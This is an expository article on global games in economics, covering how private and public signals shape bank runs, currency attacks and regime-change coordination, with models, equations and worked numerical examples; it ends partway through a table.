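# Why public information can destroy coordination: global games and belief-driven withdrawal

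## Staying or leaving when others' choices decide the outcome

A bank run occurs when many depositors withdraw their money at once because they expect the bank to fail. The withdrawals can themselves cause the failure, so even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound may have good reason to withdraw. Currency pegs, short-term debts and authoritarian governments are vulnerable in a similar way, since each lasts only while enough people support it or refrain from attacking it. Economists study such situations as coordination games, in which one person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993. In these games, each person has a slightly different and imprecise reading of the underlying conditions. Some researchers study what happens when part of the information is public, including whether a public announcement can bring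 down an institution that would otherwise have survived.

### Depositors in a queue

Banks make loans that they cannot sell quickly at a good price, and they fund those loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) traces runs to this mismatch, and *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 1983) provides the standard model of it. In the model, one unit invested grows to R > 1 after two periods, but returns only the original unit if the bank liquidates the investment after one. Some depositors learn that they need their money after one period, and the rest can wait. The bank cannot tell them apart, so it offers everyone the same contract. Anyone who withdraws early gets a fixed payment r₁, somewhat above 1, and those who wait split whatever remains equally.

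In an illustrative case, R = 2, r₁ = 1.2 and a quarter of depositors have an early need. If only that quarter withdraws, the bank pays out 0.3 per depositor, the remaining 0.7 doubles to 1.4, and each patient depositor receives about 1.87, which is better than taking 1.2. The advantage of waiting shrinks as more people withdraw, and it disappears once two thirds do. If everyone withdraws, the bank owes 1.2 per depositor but can raise only 1, so the people at the back of the queue get nothing, as would anyone who waited.

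Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. A patient depositor should do whatever they expect the other patient depositors to do, whether that is waiting or running. The run is bad for every depositor. As Diamond and Dybvig point out, it gives each of them a gamble that returns 1 on average, when holding the investment directly would have returned at least 1 with certainty.

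Diamond and Dybvig leave open what moves depositors from one equilibrium to the other. The possible triggers they list include a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast and even sunspots. The trigger need not have anything to do with the bank's condition, as long as everyone observes it. They contrast this with an older view, found in Irving Fisher's 1911 work, that depositors run because the bank's risky assets no longer cover what it owes.

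Their analysis of one traditional remedy shows how much of the trouble can lie in expectations. Suppose that the bank commits itself to stop paying once half of the depositors have withdrawn. Those who wait can then count on at least 1.6, which is more than the 1.2 available to early withdrawers. No patient depositor has a reason to run, and the bank never has to use the rule. (This works cleanly only if the bank knows how many people really need their money early.)

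### The threshold game

Much of the later theory leaves out the details of banking. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) uses a threshold game as its static benchmark. In this game, a very large number of people choose at the same moment whether to stay or withdraw, and each is too small to affect the outcome alone. The share who withdraw is w. The fundamental, θ, is the institution's underlying strength, measured as the share of withdrawals it can survive. The institution fails if w ≥ θ and survives if w < θ. The payoffs, relative to staying, are as follows.

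| | Institution fails (w ≥ θ) | Institution survives (w < θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 1 − c | −c |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The cost of withdrawing, c, is between 0 and 1. Someone who puts probability p on failure expects to gain p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c from withdrawing, which simplifies to p − c. So people withdraw when they think the chance of failure is at least c.

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe investors who must each decide whether to renew a loan to a project. An investor who renews gets 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it collapses, and one who refuses takes collateral worth, say, 0.7. Refusing therefore gains 0.7 if the project collapses and loses 0.3 if it succeeds, so c = 0.3, and the investor pulls out if the risk of collapse exceeds 30 per cent. The example also shows that failure is bad for the investors, since they each get 1 if all renew and 0.7 if all refuse.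 The table cannot show this because it gives payoffs only relative to staying.

Angeletos and his co-authors list other readings of the same game. Speculators who sell a currency may force the central bank to abandon its peg, and citizens who join a revolt may topple a dictator. In these readings, "withdrawing" means attacking, and many people would welcome the failure. This doesn't change the mathematics, but any judgment about whether disclosure does harm has to take it into account.

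Strategic complementarity drives all these cases, meaning that withdrawing becomes more attractive, or at least no less attractive, as more people withdraw. In the threshold game, the gain from withdrawing is −c for every w below θ and 1 − c once w reaches θ. Actual bank runs fit the condition less well. In the numerical example above, the bank runs out of money once more than five sixths of depositors join the queue. Beyond that point, the average return from joining falls from 1.2 towards 1 as the queue grows, while waiting brings nothing, so the incentive to withdraw weakens. Morris and Shin note that Goldstein and Pauzner's bank-run model violates the condition, and that their proof of a unique equilibrium needed a special assumption about the noise.

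The linear game is a simpler model with no failure event. Staying yields θ − w and withdrawing yields 0, so each departure slightly lowers the payoff of everyone who remains. The game is easier to solve, and complementarity holds throughout.

### Where the fundamental settles the matter and where it does not

In two ranges of θ, called the dominance regions, a person's best choice doesn't depend on what others do. If θ is 0 or less, the institution fails even if everyone stays, so withdrawing is best. A bank whose losses have already wiped out its assets is in this region. Staying is best if θ is above 1, because the institution survives even if everyone leaves, as a bank would if it had enough cash to repay every depositor tomorrow.

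Between them the game has two equilibria if everyone knows θ, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Let θ = 0.6. If all stay, then w = 0, the institution survives, and a lone leaver would lose c. If all withdraw, then w = 1, the institution fails, and a lone stayer would forgo 1 − c. No intermediate share is an equilibrium, because if fewer than 60 per cent withdraw, those who withdrew would have done better to stay, and if 60 per cent or more withdraw, those who stayed would have done better to leave.

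The same reasoning holds at θ = 0.05 and at θ = 0.95. On this account, a bank that 6 per cent of its depositors could bring down is no more certain to fail than one that could withstand the loss of 94 per cent. That is hard to believe, and it leaves the theory without a prediction across the whole middle range. Morris and Shin blame two assumptions that theorists make for convenience: that the fundamentals are common knowledge, and that people in equilibrium are certain of what everyone else will do. Together, these assumptions let beliefs and actions match perfectly, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both self-sustaining outcomes.

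### Knowing what others know

Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than mutual knowledge, which requires only that each member of a group knows a fact. For the fact to be common knowledge, each must also know that each knows it, know that each knows that each knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a story about a barbecue. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person has sauce on their face, and that a bell will ring repeatedly until anyone messy has wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have reached for a napkin at once if they had seen only clean faces, so their own face must be messy. Both wipe their faces at the second ring.

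Both diners already knew what the cook announced, but before the announcement neither could be sure that the other knew it. A public statement can therefore change what people do even if they learn nothing new about the world from it, which is why the theory of runs treats public information separately. A depositor who is confident that a bank is sound may still withdraw for fear that other depositors think it unsound, or that they think others think so. Game theorists call these beliefs about beliefs higher-order beliefs.

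Global games make them manageable by specifying exactly what each person sees. In the usual version each person receives a private signal x, equal to θ plus random noise, which nobody else sees. Everyone also sees a public signal z, another noisy reading of θ, and it is common knowledge that everyone sees it. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its noise, so a more precise signal strays less from the truth. The letter β stands for the precision of private signals and α for that of the public one. (Angeletos and colleagues treat z as the average of a belief about θ that everyone starts with, which comes to the same thing if people have no other information.)

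People combine the two signals by Bayesian updating, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With normally distributed noise the result is a weighted average:

best estimate of θ = (βx + αz) / (β + α), with precision β + α.

Suppose a depositor sees a private signal x = 0.2 and a public signal z = 0.8, and the two are equally precise. The depositor's estimate of θ is their average, 0.5. The depositor's best guess of another depositor's private signal is also 0.5, and the other has certainly seen the public 0.8, so the depositor expects the other's estimate to be 0.65. Repeating this reasoning gives 0.725 for what the depositor expects others to think others estimate. Although the two signals are equally good evidence about the bank, the public signal has a weight of one half in the estimate of θ, three quarters in the estimate of other people's estimates, and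 seven eighths at the step after that.

Morris and Shin use this kind of reasoning to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. Each trader knows that the others heard the remark too, so a strong response can be rational for a trader who cares how they will respond.

When people have private signals, a natural strategy is to withdraw if one's signal falls below some cutoff, x*. The higher the fundamental, θ, the fewer people receive signals below x*, so a smaller share withdraws. At the critical state, θ*, that share is just large enough to make the institution fail, and the institution also fails at any lower θ. When private signals are precise enough relative to the public signal, the game has a single equilibrium, with one cutoff and one critical state.

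### What "destroying coordination" and "transparency" can mean

People who say that public information destroys coordination may mean any of three effects, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

Suppose that private signals lead to a single equilibrium with a critical state of 0.5, so a bank with θ = 0.6 survives. A sufficiently precise public signal can restore multiple equilibria, and the same bank may fail in one of them. Depositors can then no longer be sure that a strength of 0.6 is enough, even though the bank is no weaker and the news need not be bad.

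Public news can also raise the critical state while leaving a single equilibrium. If a gloomy announcement raises θ* from 0.5 to 0.65, the bank at 0.6 fails for certain. The content of the news matters as much as its precision. Encouraging news lowers the critical state in the same way, so this effect is not a general argument against disclosure.

In the remaining, simpler case, depositors stay at a bank with θ = 0.2 because they believe it is far stronger. They leave when an accurate report reveals a weakness that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This is closer to Fisher's kind of run, and publicity may have little to do with it. If each depositor would also have left after receiving the same report privately, without knowing that anyone else had it, the cause is the bank's condition, or perhaps the decision to disclose it, but hardly the fact that they all heard it together.

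"Transparency" can also mean either more precise private signals (a higher β) or a more precise public one (a higher α). A regulator who requires banks to publish detailed accounts probably raises β more than α, because different readers will draw different conclusions from them. A regulator who publishes a single grade for each bank raises α. The two policies can have opposite effects on the number of equilibria, since a higher β favours a single equilibrium and a higher α favours several.

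The precision of private signals also affects how people respond to a policy they can all see. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) finds that when private signals are very noisy, a larger intervention helps the policymaker if the regime is strong, because it reassures people and deters attacks, but hurts the policymaker if the regime is weak. When private signals are precise, the same intervention adds cost without improving anyone's beliefs.

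## How private noise leaves a single equilibrium

When θ is common knowledge, the linear game (θ − w for staying, 0 for withdrawing) has two equilibria at every θ between 0 and 1, as does the threshold game. Carlsson and van Damme proved that a little private noise leaves only one. They studied two investors, but Morris and Shin point out that the solution is the same for any number of people, so the proof can use a large population.

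For now there is no public signal, and the noise in each private signal x is normally distributed with standard deviation σ (so β = 1/σ²). Before seeing x, people regard every value of θ as equally likely. No probability distribution is uniform over an infinite line, but this "flat prior" gives sensible beliefs once a signal arrives. Someone who sees x believes that θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ. Another person's signal equals θ plus its own independent error, so the person who sees x believes that the other signal is normally distributed around x with the larger standard deviation √2·σ.

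### Closing in from both ends

Suppose that everyone else withdraws when their signal is below some cutoff k. A person with signal x then expects a share Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)) of the others to withdraw, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Their expected gain from staying is x minus that share. The gain rises with x, so the best reply is also a cutoff, b(k), and it is the value of x that solves

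x = Φ((k − x)/(√2·σ)).

The more readily others withdraw, the better the signal a person needs before staying, so b(k) rises with k.

The proof doesn't have to assume that others use a cutoff. Anyone with a signal x above 1 stays whatever the others do, because the expected payoff from staying is at least x − 1, even if everyone else leaves. Everyone can work this out, so in the worst case all those with signals below 1 withdraw. Even then, anyone with a signal above b(1) does best to stay. Everyone can work that out too, so the worst case is now that all those with signals below b(1) withdraw, which lowers the bound again, to b(b(1)). The same reasoning raises a lower bound from 0, since anyone with a signal below 0 withdraws. The bounds for σ = 0.1 are as follows.

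| Round | Everyone stays if x is above | Everyone withdraws if x is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.148 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 6 | 0.601 | 0.399 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The upper bounds keep falling towards a cutoff that is its own best reply, k = b(k). Putting x = k in the equation gives k = Φ(0) = 1/2, which is the only solution. The lower bounds rise to the same point, so people stay if their signal is above one half and withdraw if it is below. Game theorists call an action rationalizable if it survives this kind of repeated elimination. Here only one action is rationalizable at each signal, except at a signal of exactly one half. This is a stronger result than having a single equilibrium.

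Surprisingly, the reasoning takes more steps when there is less noise. With σ = 0.1, thirteen applications of b bring the upper bound within 0.01 of one half, but with σ = 0.01 it takes more than a hundred. A theory of bank runs would be weak if it depended on depositors working through all these steps.

### Why the size of the noise drops out

The cutoff is one half for any positive σ, however small, yet both equilibria return at σ = 0. The cutoff doesn't change with the size of σ because a person with a more precise signal knows more about θ but no more about how their signal compares with other people's. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, use the example of a student who learns only their own exam mark. A high mark may mean that the student is near the top of the class, or that the exam was easy and others did even better. A person's rank belief is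 the share of other people they expect to have a lower signal. With a flat prior, it is one half at every signal.

In fact the person has no idea of their rank. If the fundamental is θ, the share of people with signals below x is Φ((x − θ)/σ). To someone who has seen x, (x − θ)/σ is a standard normal variable, and applying Φ to such a variable gives a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This is true whatever the value of σ, so a person exactly at the cutoff may know θ to three decimal places and still think it as likely that 5 per cent of the others will withdraw as that 50 or 95 per cent will. That person no longer has the certainty about other people's choices that sustained the two equilibria.

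An action is risk-dominant if it is best when every share of others withdrawing, from none to all, is equally likely. The average share is then one half, so in the linear game staying is risk-dominant when θ is above one half. In Morris and Shin's shortcut, a person takes their signal as their estimate of θ, treats every share of withdrawals as equally likely, and chooses the best action. This gives the equilibrium choice at every signal, even though the belief about withdrawals is correct only at the cutoff. At x = 0.7 with σ = 0.1, for example, the gain from staying is 0.2 under the shortcut. In equilibrium the person expects only about 8 per cent of others to withdraw, so the true gain is 0.62, but they stay either way.

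The result does not depend on normally distributed noise or a flat prior. Morris and Shin prove uniqueness for almost any noise distribution when the prior is flat. With any other smooth prior, as the noise shrinks, the cutoff converges to the same value, because a precise signal narrows θ to a small range over which the prior is nearly flat.

The single equilibrium can be a bad one. If everyone stays, each person gets θ, which is better than nothing whenever θ is positive. Yet with very little noise, nearly everyone withdraws when θ is between 0 and one half. Drawing on work by Baliga and Morris, Morris and Shin consider whether communication can help when two partners announce their signals before they choose. Honest announcements can bring about the efficient outcome as long as a partner who plans to leave gains nothing from the other staying. If that partner does gain, each has a reason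 to announce good news whatever they have seen, so the announcements are no longer honest. Depositors have this incentive, since anyone about to withdraw would like the rest to leave their money in the bank.

### The critical state of the threshold game

In the threshold game the payoff jumps when w reaches θ, so the whole distribution of w matters as well as its average. Keep the flat prior and the normal noise, and let x* be the cutoff. At fundamental θ, the share who withdraw is Φ((x* − θ)/σ). At the critical state θ* that share is only just enough to make the institution fail:

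Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

A person whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent, which means that they put the chance of failure at c, the cost of withdrawing:

Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c.

The terms inside the brackets are the same except for their sign, and Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z), so the two left-hand sides add up to 1. Therefore θ* + c = 1, or

**θ* = 1 − c.**

Rank beliefs give the same answer without the algebra. The person at the cutoff thinks every w is equally likely, and the institution fails if w is at least θ*, so they assign failure a probability of 1 − θ*. They are indifferent when that probability equals c.

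Elimination from both ends again rules out everything else, and shows how fear spreads from hopeless institutions to sound ones. Let c = 0.3 and σ = 0.1. People with signals below about 0.05 withdraw whatever they expect others to do, because they see more than a 30 per cent chance that θ is below 0 and the institution is doomed. Their withdrawals alone bring down any institution with θ up to 0.15. Knowing this, people with signals up to 0.21 also withdraw, which brings down institutions with θ up to 0.27, and the next step raises that threshold to 0.36. Confidence spreads downwards from the strongest institutions in the same way, making those with θ above 0.92 safe, then those above 0.86, then those above 0.82. The two sequences meet at θ = 0.7.

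So an institution with θ = 0.6 fails, although under common knowledge it had an equilibrium in which it survived. The theory also no longer makes the same prediction for strengths of 0.05 and 0.95. The size of the noise affects only how sharp the break at 0.7 is. At θ = 0.8 with σ = 0.1, the institution loses about 32 per cent of its supporters and survives, whereas with σ = 0.01 it loses almost nobody. As σ approaches zero, institutions with strength just below 0.7 lose all their supporters, and those just above it keep them all.

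Morris and Shin use the result to price a loan backed by collateral. If the collateral is worth κ to a lender who refuses to renew, then c = 1 − κ and the project collapses if θ is at or below κ. More collateral pays each lender more after a collapse, but it also makes collapse more likely because it lowers the cost of refusing. In the case they plot, the project survives as long as the share of lenders who refuse stays below θ/10, and lenders start from a standard normal belief about θ. A loan that promises to pay 1 is then worth 0.5 with no collateral but only about 0.22 with collateral of 0.2.

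### Currency attacks, tied to fundamentals but avoidable

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper on currency attacks brought this reasoning into the study of financial crises. A central bank holds its currency at a fixed rate e*, and speculators can each pay a cost t to sell one unit of it short. If enough of them do so, the bank gives up and the currency drops to the rate ζ(θ) that the fundamentals support, so each attacker gains e* − ζ(θ) before costs. The share of speculators needed to break the peg, a(θ), is larger when the fundamentals are better. With very precise private signals, the critical state solves

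(1 − a(θ*)) · (e* − ζ(θ*)) = t.

The first bracket is the probability that enough speculators attack if every share of speculators attacking is equally likely, and the second is what an attacker gains when enough do. The original paper misstated this condition, and Morris and Shin credit Heinemann with the correction. If a(θ) is θ and the gain is always 1, the condition reduces to θ* = 1 − t, which is θ* = 1 − c with t in place of c.

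Suppose that a broken peg would earn an attacker 0.4 and that attacking costs 0.1. Then 1 − a = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 at the threshold, so a peg will fall if breaking it takes fewer than three quarters of speculators. If the cost drops to 0.02, the threshold rises to 95 per cent.

In the 1998 model, unlike earlier ones, two countries with the same fundamentals and the same costs of attack have the same outcome. But unless its fundamentals are hopeless, a peg still collapses only because speculators expect one another to attack, and it would have held without an attack. Foreign currency reserves can therefore help protect a peg even if the central bank never spends them. Morris and Shin find that when private signals are very precise, extra reserves make a collapse less likely entirely because fewer speculators attack, not because the bank withstands attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

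For lenders who pull out of a viable project such a collapse is a waste, though speculators profit from theirs.

The 1998 account complicates the distinction policymakers often draw between fundamental and self-fulfilling crises. In *Multiple equilibria?*, a Bundesbank guide, Anand and König (2026) recommend global games for telling the two apart and for judging when liquidity support or disclosure rules would help. In the threshold game, a collapse at θ below 0 is purely fundamental. A collapse between 0 and 1 − c is both fundamental and self-fulfilling, because weak fundamentals determine that it happens and expectations bring it about.

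### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein had already shown in 1989 that almost-common knowledge can lead to quite different behaviour from common knowledge. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) gives a version of his electronic mail game that fits the linear game with two people, here called Ann and Bob. The fundamental is either −0.4 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only Ann sees which. If it is 0.4, her computer sends Bob a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

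If θ is −0.4, Ann withdraws. If Bob has received nothing, he puts a probability of two thirds on −0.4, so he withdraws too. If θ is 0.4 and Ann has had no reply, either her message was lost (probability one half) or Bob's reply was (probability one quarter). She therefore thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Bob heard nothing and will withdraw. Staying would earn her at most 0.4 − 0.67, so she withdraws. Bob reasons in the same way if he has received only one message, and the same argument applies after any number of messages. After twenty, both know that θ is 0.4, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels, yet both still withdraw. If θ = 0.4 were common knowledge, both could stay.

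More reliable computers wouldn't help. Even if only one message in a hundred went missing, someone still waiting for a reply would think there was a 0.5025 probability that their own last message had been lost, and staying is the better choice only if that probability is below 0.4. However reliable the computers are, each person thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is a step behind, which is close to a rank belief of one half.

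Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, find the same thing in a large population. In their model, news travels round a circle of people and stops at a random moment. Suppose people take a risky action only after hearing the news a certain number of times. Someone who has heard it exactly that many times expects fewer than half of the others to have heard it as often, and the action is worth taking only if more than half take it. So nobody takes it, provided those who have heard nothing don't take it either.

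### Other small doubts, other outcomes

Carlsson and van Damme's noise is only one way of departing slightly from common knowledge, and Weinstein and Yildiz show that the outcome depends on which one is used. They replace the bad fundamental in the e-mail game, −0.4, with a very good one, 1.2, at which staying is best whatever the other person does. Messages still go out only when θ is 0.4. Now Ann stays if θ is 1.2, and Bob stays if he has heard nothing, since he thinks 1.2 likely. The same step-by-step argument then shows that both people always stay at θ = 0.4. An observer who had confirmed twenty levels of mutual knowledge that θ is 0.4 could not tell which of the two games the people were in, and so could not predict what they would do.

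Another of their examples, taken from Morris and Shin, adds a public signal z. As the noise in both signals shrinks, the private ones become far more precise than z, though not fast enough for z to stop mattering, and there is always a single equilibrium. In the limit, if z is 0.3 people withdraw unless their estimate of θ is above about 0.82. If z is 0.7, they stay as long as it is above about 0.18. By varying z one can select either outcome at any θ between 0 and 1. (When θ is far from z, admittedly, the case becomes extremely unlikely beforehand.)

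Their general theorem covers any game in which each action is the best choice at some value of the fundamentals. For any rationalizable action in a model with finitely many possible states of belief, there are other beliefs under which that action is the only rationalizable one, and these can match the original beliefs as closely as one likes, to as many levels as one likes. If nobody can observe more than a few levels of other people's beliefs, the unique prediction of a global game is only as reliable as its assumption about the noise.

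One reply concerns what counts as a small change. Both e-mail games start with a probability of only one half that θ = 0.4, far from near-certainty. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that if θ = 0.4 has to be very likely from the outset, as in work by Kajii and Morris, a nearby model can still select withdrawing but none can select staying. They answer that in many real situations there is no such starting point, only the beliefs people have.

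Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, meet the objection more directly. They work with beliefs themselves, without assuming any particular kind of signal, and show that only one action is rationalizable when there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs. They argue that this condition drives the earlier results. In the case that matters here, each person thinks they are equally likely to be more or less optimistic than another person, is nearly certain that others think the same about themselves, and so on.

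Balbus and colleagues extend the argument to a continuum of people and show what follows when its assumptions hold only approximately. Suppose that rank beliefs are within 0.05 of one half, that each person expects at least 95 per cent of the others to have such beliefs, and so on for higher-order beliefs. Then staying is the only rationalizable action for someone who estimates θ at more than 0.6, and withdrawing is the only rationalizable action for someone who estimates it at less than 0.4. The theorem does not determine the action for estimates in between.

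Weinstein and Yildiz's counterexamples depend on lopsided rank beliefs. In the version that leads to staying, Ann and Bob each think there is a two-thirds chance that the other has seen fewer messages and is therefore more optimistic. That probability falls towards one half as messages become more reliable, and once fewer than a third of them go missing, the argument for staying stops after its first steps. In the public-signal example, the person at the cutoff of 0.82 expects 82 per cent of the others to have lower signals.

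This doesn't refute the theorem, but it replaces an unanswerable question about the exact form of everyone's doubts at every level with one that can at least be investigated, which is whether people near the point of withdrawing think of themselves as typical. For this reason, Morris and Shin (2007) warn against taking the noisy signals too literally. They find that when people do think of themselves as typical, an action that costs p and needs a share q of people to join is the only rationalizable choice if p + q < 1. For withdrawals, this condition is again θ < 1 − c. Vanishing noise can produce such beliefs, but so can large shocks, as Morris and Yildiz (2019) show in *Crises*.

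The results also depend on how people deal with uncertainty. In the threshold game, only the difference between the two actions' payoffs matters, which is why currency attacks and runs by lenders have the same solution. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (Ui, 2024) drops that feature by assuming that people don't know how accurate their signals are and judge each action by its worst case. Suppose investors gain 2 if a project succeeds and lose 1 if it fails, and success requires both good conditions and investment by more than two thirds of them. Investors with bad signals stay out because they fear the signals are accurate. Those with good signals also stay out, because they fear that signals are worthless, in which case half of the others have bad signals and too few will invest for the project to succeed.

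Ui finds that, in general, doubt about the quality of information favours whichever action has a fixed payoff. Such doubt protects a currency, because speculators get a fixed payoff by not attacking, but it makes a debt crisis more likely, because lenders get a fixed payoff by refusing to renew their loans.

### When people depend only on their neighbours

In all these models, each person's payoff depends on the whole population or on a single partner. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study a network in which each person needs only their immediate neighbours to stay. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and each person receives one signal that is correct with probability p. Each person then learns the signals of everyone within r steps of them. A person gains from staying only if conditions are good and every neighbour stays,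 so they stay only if they think the probability of both is at least q.

If the network is a line, sharing more signals may achieve nothing. Let p = 0.7 and q = 0.8. Someone far down the line who sees only bad signals withdraws. The person next to them sees all but one of the same signals, and the missing one is bad with a probability of at least 0.3. There is then at most a 70 per cent chance that the first person stays, so the second withdraws too. The same argument applies to each person along the line, including those who share no signals with the first. Even someone who sees only good signals therefore withdraws, however large r is. Rospuskova and colleagues compare this to the electronic mail game, with distance along the line in place of the number of messages.

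The conclusion changes on a two-dimensional grid. With r = 10, a person sees 221 signals, and each neighbour sees 21 that the person doesn't; with r = 100, each neighbour sees 201 that the person doesn't. No one can confidently predict a single unseen signal, but people can easily predict roughly how many out of 201 will be good if conditions are good. They can then be nearly sure that their neighbours have favourable evidence, that those neighbours are nearly sure the same is true of their own neighbours, and so on across the grid. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that, for any q below 1, a large enough r allows an equilibrium in which people almost always stay when conditions are good and withdraw when they are bad.

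Always withdrawing is also an equilibrium on the grid, because withdrawing is the best reply if everyone else always withdraws. Sharing private information widely enough therefore brings back multiple equilibria, including one with good coordination. The model assumes that people pass on their signals honestly and that nobody beyond their neighbours affects their payoff. These assumptions may suit a protest that spreads among friends, but they describe depositors poorly, because withdrawals by strangers put depositors' money at risk.

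## What a public signal does to the equilibrium

Depositors usually have some information in common, such as a credit rating or a statement from a regulator. The public signal z represents this kind of news. In this model, its error is normally distributed with precision α, and the signal comes from outside the game, unlike a market price, which depends on what people do.

### The new critical state

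With private signals alone, two conditions gave a critical state of 1 − c. The public signal changes only one of them. If people withdraw when their private signal is below x*, an institution at the critical state still loses just enough supporters to fail:

Φ(√β(x* − θ*)) = θ*.

The person at the cutoff, however, now estimates θ by the weighted average of both signals, and is indifferent when the chance of failure equals c:

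Φ(√(α + β) · (θ* − (βx* + αz)/(α + β))) = c.

The first condition gives x* = θ* + Φ⁻¹(θ*)/√β, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Substituting this into the second and rearranging gives

**θ* = Φ( (α/√β)(θ* − z) − √((α + β)/β) · Φ⁻¹(c) ).**

Metz (2003, first published in 2002) derives this equation in *Private and Public Information in Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* for speculators who pay t for a chance to gain D, so c = t/D. When α = 0, it reduces to the earlier answer, 1 − c. Otherwise, θ* appears on both sides. If people expect stronger institutions to fail, they withdraw at higher signals, and stronger institutions do fail.

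From here on, suppose c = 1/2 and private noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so β = 100. Since Φ⁻¹(1/2) is zero, the equation becomes θ* = Φ((α/10)(θ* − z)). Without a public signal, the critical state is 0.5.

### From one equilibrium to three

When θ* rises slightly, the right-hand side of the equation rises by α/√β times the normal density, which is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If α/√β is at most √(2π), about 2.51, the right-hand side therefore never rises faster than the left, and the two can be equal at only one point. If α/√β is larger, there is some z at which the two sides are equal at θ* = 1/2 and the right-hand side is the steeper. But the right-hand side is above 0 when θ* is 0 and below 1 when θ* is 1, so the two must meet again on either side. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every z exactly when

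**α/√β ≤ √(2π).**

In the example, this limit is α ≈ 25, or a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the public noise. Several equilibria become possible once the standard deviation falls below this level, even though each private signal is still twice as accurate as the public one and z gets only a fifth of the weight in anyone's estimate of θ.

With α = 40 and z = 0.5, there are now three critical states, at about 0.03, 0.5 and 0.97. At a bank with θ = 0.6, the typical depositor estimates the bank's strength at 0.57. In the equilibrium with the highest critical state, depositors withdraw if their private signal is below about 1.16, so almost all of them withdraw. In the equilibrium with the lowest, they withdraw only if it is below about −0.16, so almost none do. Even a bank with θ = 0.05 survives in that equilibrium, because only 2 per cent of its depositors withdraw.

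The middle equilibrium is unstable. If depositors expect banks with strengths up to 0.51 to fail, they withdraw readily enough to bring down banks with strengths up to 0.511. Expecting that, they withdraw even more readily, and this continues until banks with strengths up to 0.97 fail. After a slight shift in the other direction, the process continues until only banks with strengths up to 0.03 fail.

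The critical states for different announcements are as follows.

| Precision of public signal (α) | z = 0.3 | z = 0.5 | z = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.997 | 0.03, 0.5 or 0.97 | 0.003 |

Even at α = 40, there are three equilibria only if the public signal z is between about 0.41 and 0.59; otherwise there is one. Metz therefore calls the condition sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium, which is correct for a given announcement. The range of z that allows three equilibria widens as the public signal becomes more precise. At α = 200 it runs from about 0.12 to 0.88, and in the limit it covers everything between 0 and 1, as it does when θ is common knowledge.

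When the news is bad (z = 0.3), raising its precision α to 40 therefore makes almost every institution fail, but raising α to 200 brings back an equilibrium in which almost all survive. Metz notices this possibility for economies with bad fundamentals, but doubts that anyone would prefer the extra uncertainty.

The limit on α/√β also depends on how much damage each withdrawal does. A withdrawal does more damage, for example, when a bank must sell its assets at a steep discount to pay depositors. *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change* (Szkup, 2020) gives the condition for a wider class of games. If an institution fails once λw reaches θ, so that each withdrawal does λ times as much damage, the limit falls to √(2π)/λ. With λ = 2, the example would have a unique equilibrium for every z only up to α ≈ 12.5.

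In the linear game, which has no failure event, the equilibrium remains unique with slightly more public information. Morris and Shin prove that it is unique for every z if and only if (α²/β)(α + β)/(α + 2β) is at most 2π. With β = 100, this holds for α up to about 33.

### How a signal with little weight can matter so much

The uniqueness condition compares α with the square root of β, although the weights in a person's estimate depend on α and β themselves. The reason lies in rank beliefs. Suppose that z is below the critical state. With c = 1/2, the person at the cutoff has an estimate of exactly θ*, which lies between z and their own signal. Their signal is therefore better than what they believe to be the truth, so they expect most other people to have seen something worse. The gap between their signal and their estimate is

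x* − θ* = (α/β)(θ* − z).

Private signals scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1/√β. Dividing the gap by this standard deviation gives (α/√β)(θ* − z), the term in the equation for the critical state. For example, at α = 20 and z = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.99 and the estimate is 0.875, so the gap is 0.115, slightly more than one standard deviation. The person at the cutoff then expects about 80 per cent of the others to have lower signals, compared with half without z.

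If both signals become more precise while α/√β stays at 2, the weight of z in the estimate falls towards zero. But the gap shrinks only as fast as the scatter of private signals, so the critical state for z = 0.3 does not move.

| Private noise | Public noise | Weight of z in the estimate | Gap at the cutoff | Critical state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 17% | 0.115 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 2% | 0.0115 | 0.875 |
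| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.2% | 0.00115 | 0.875 |

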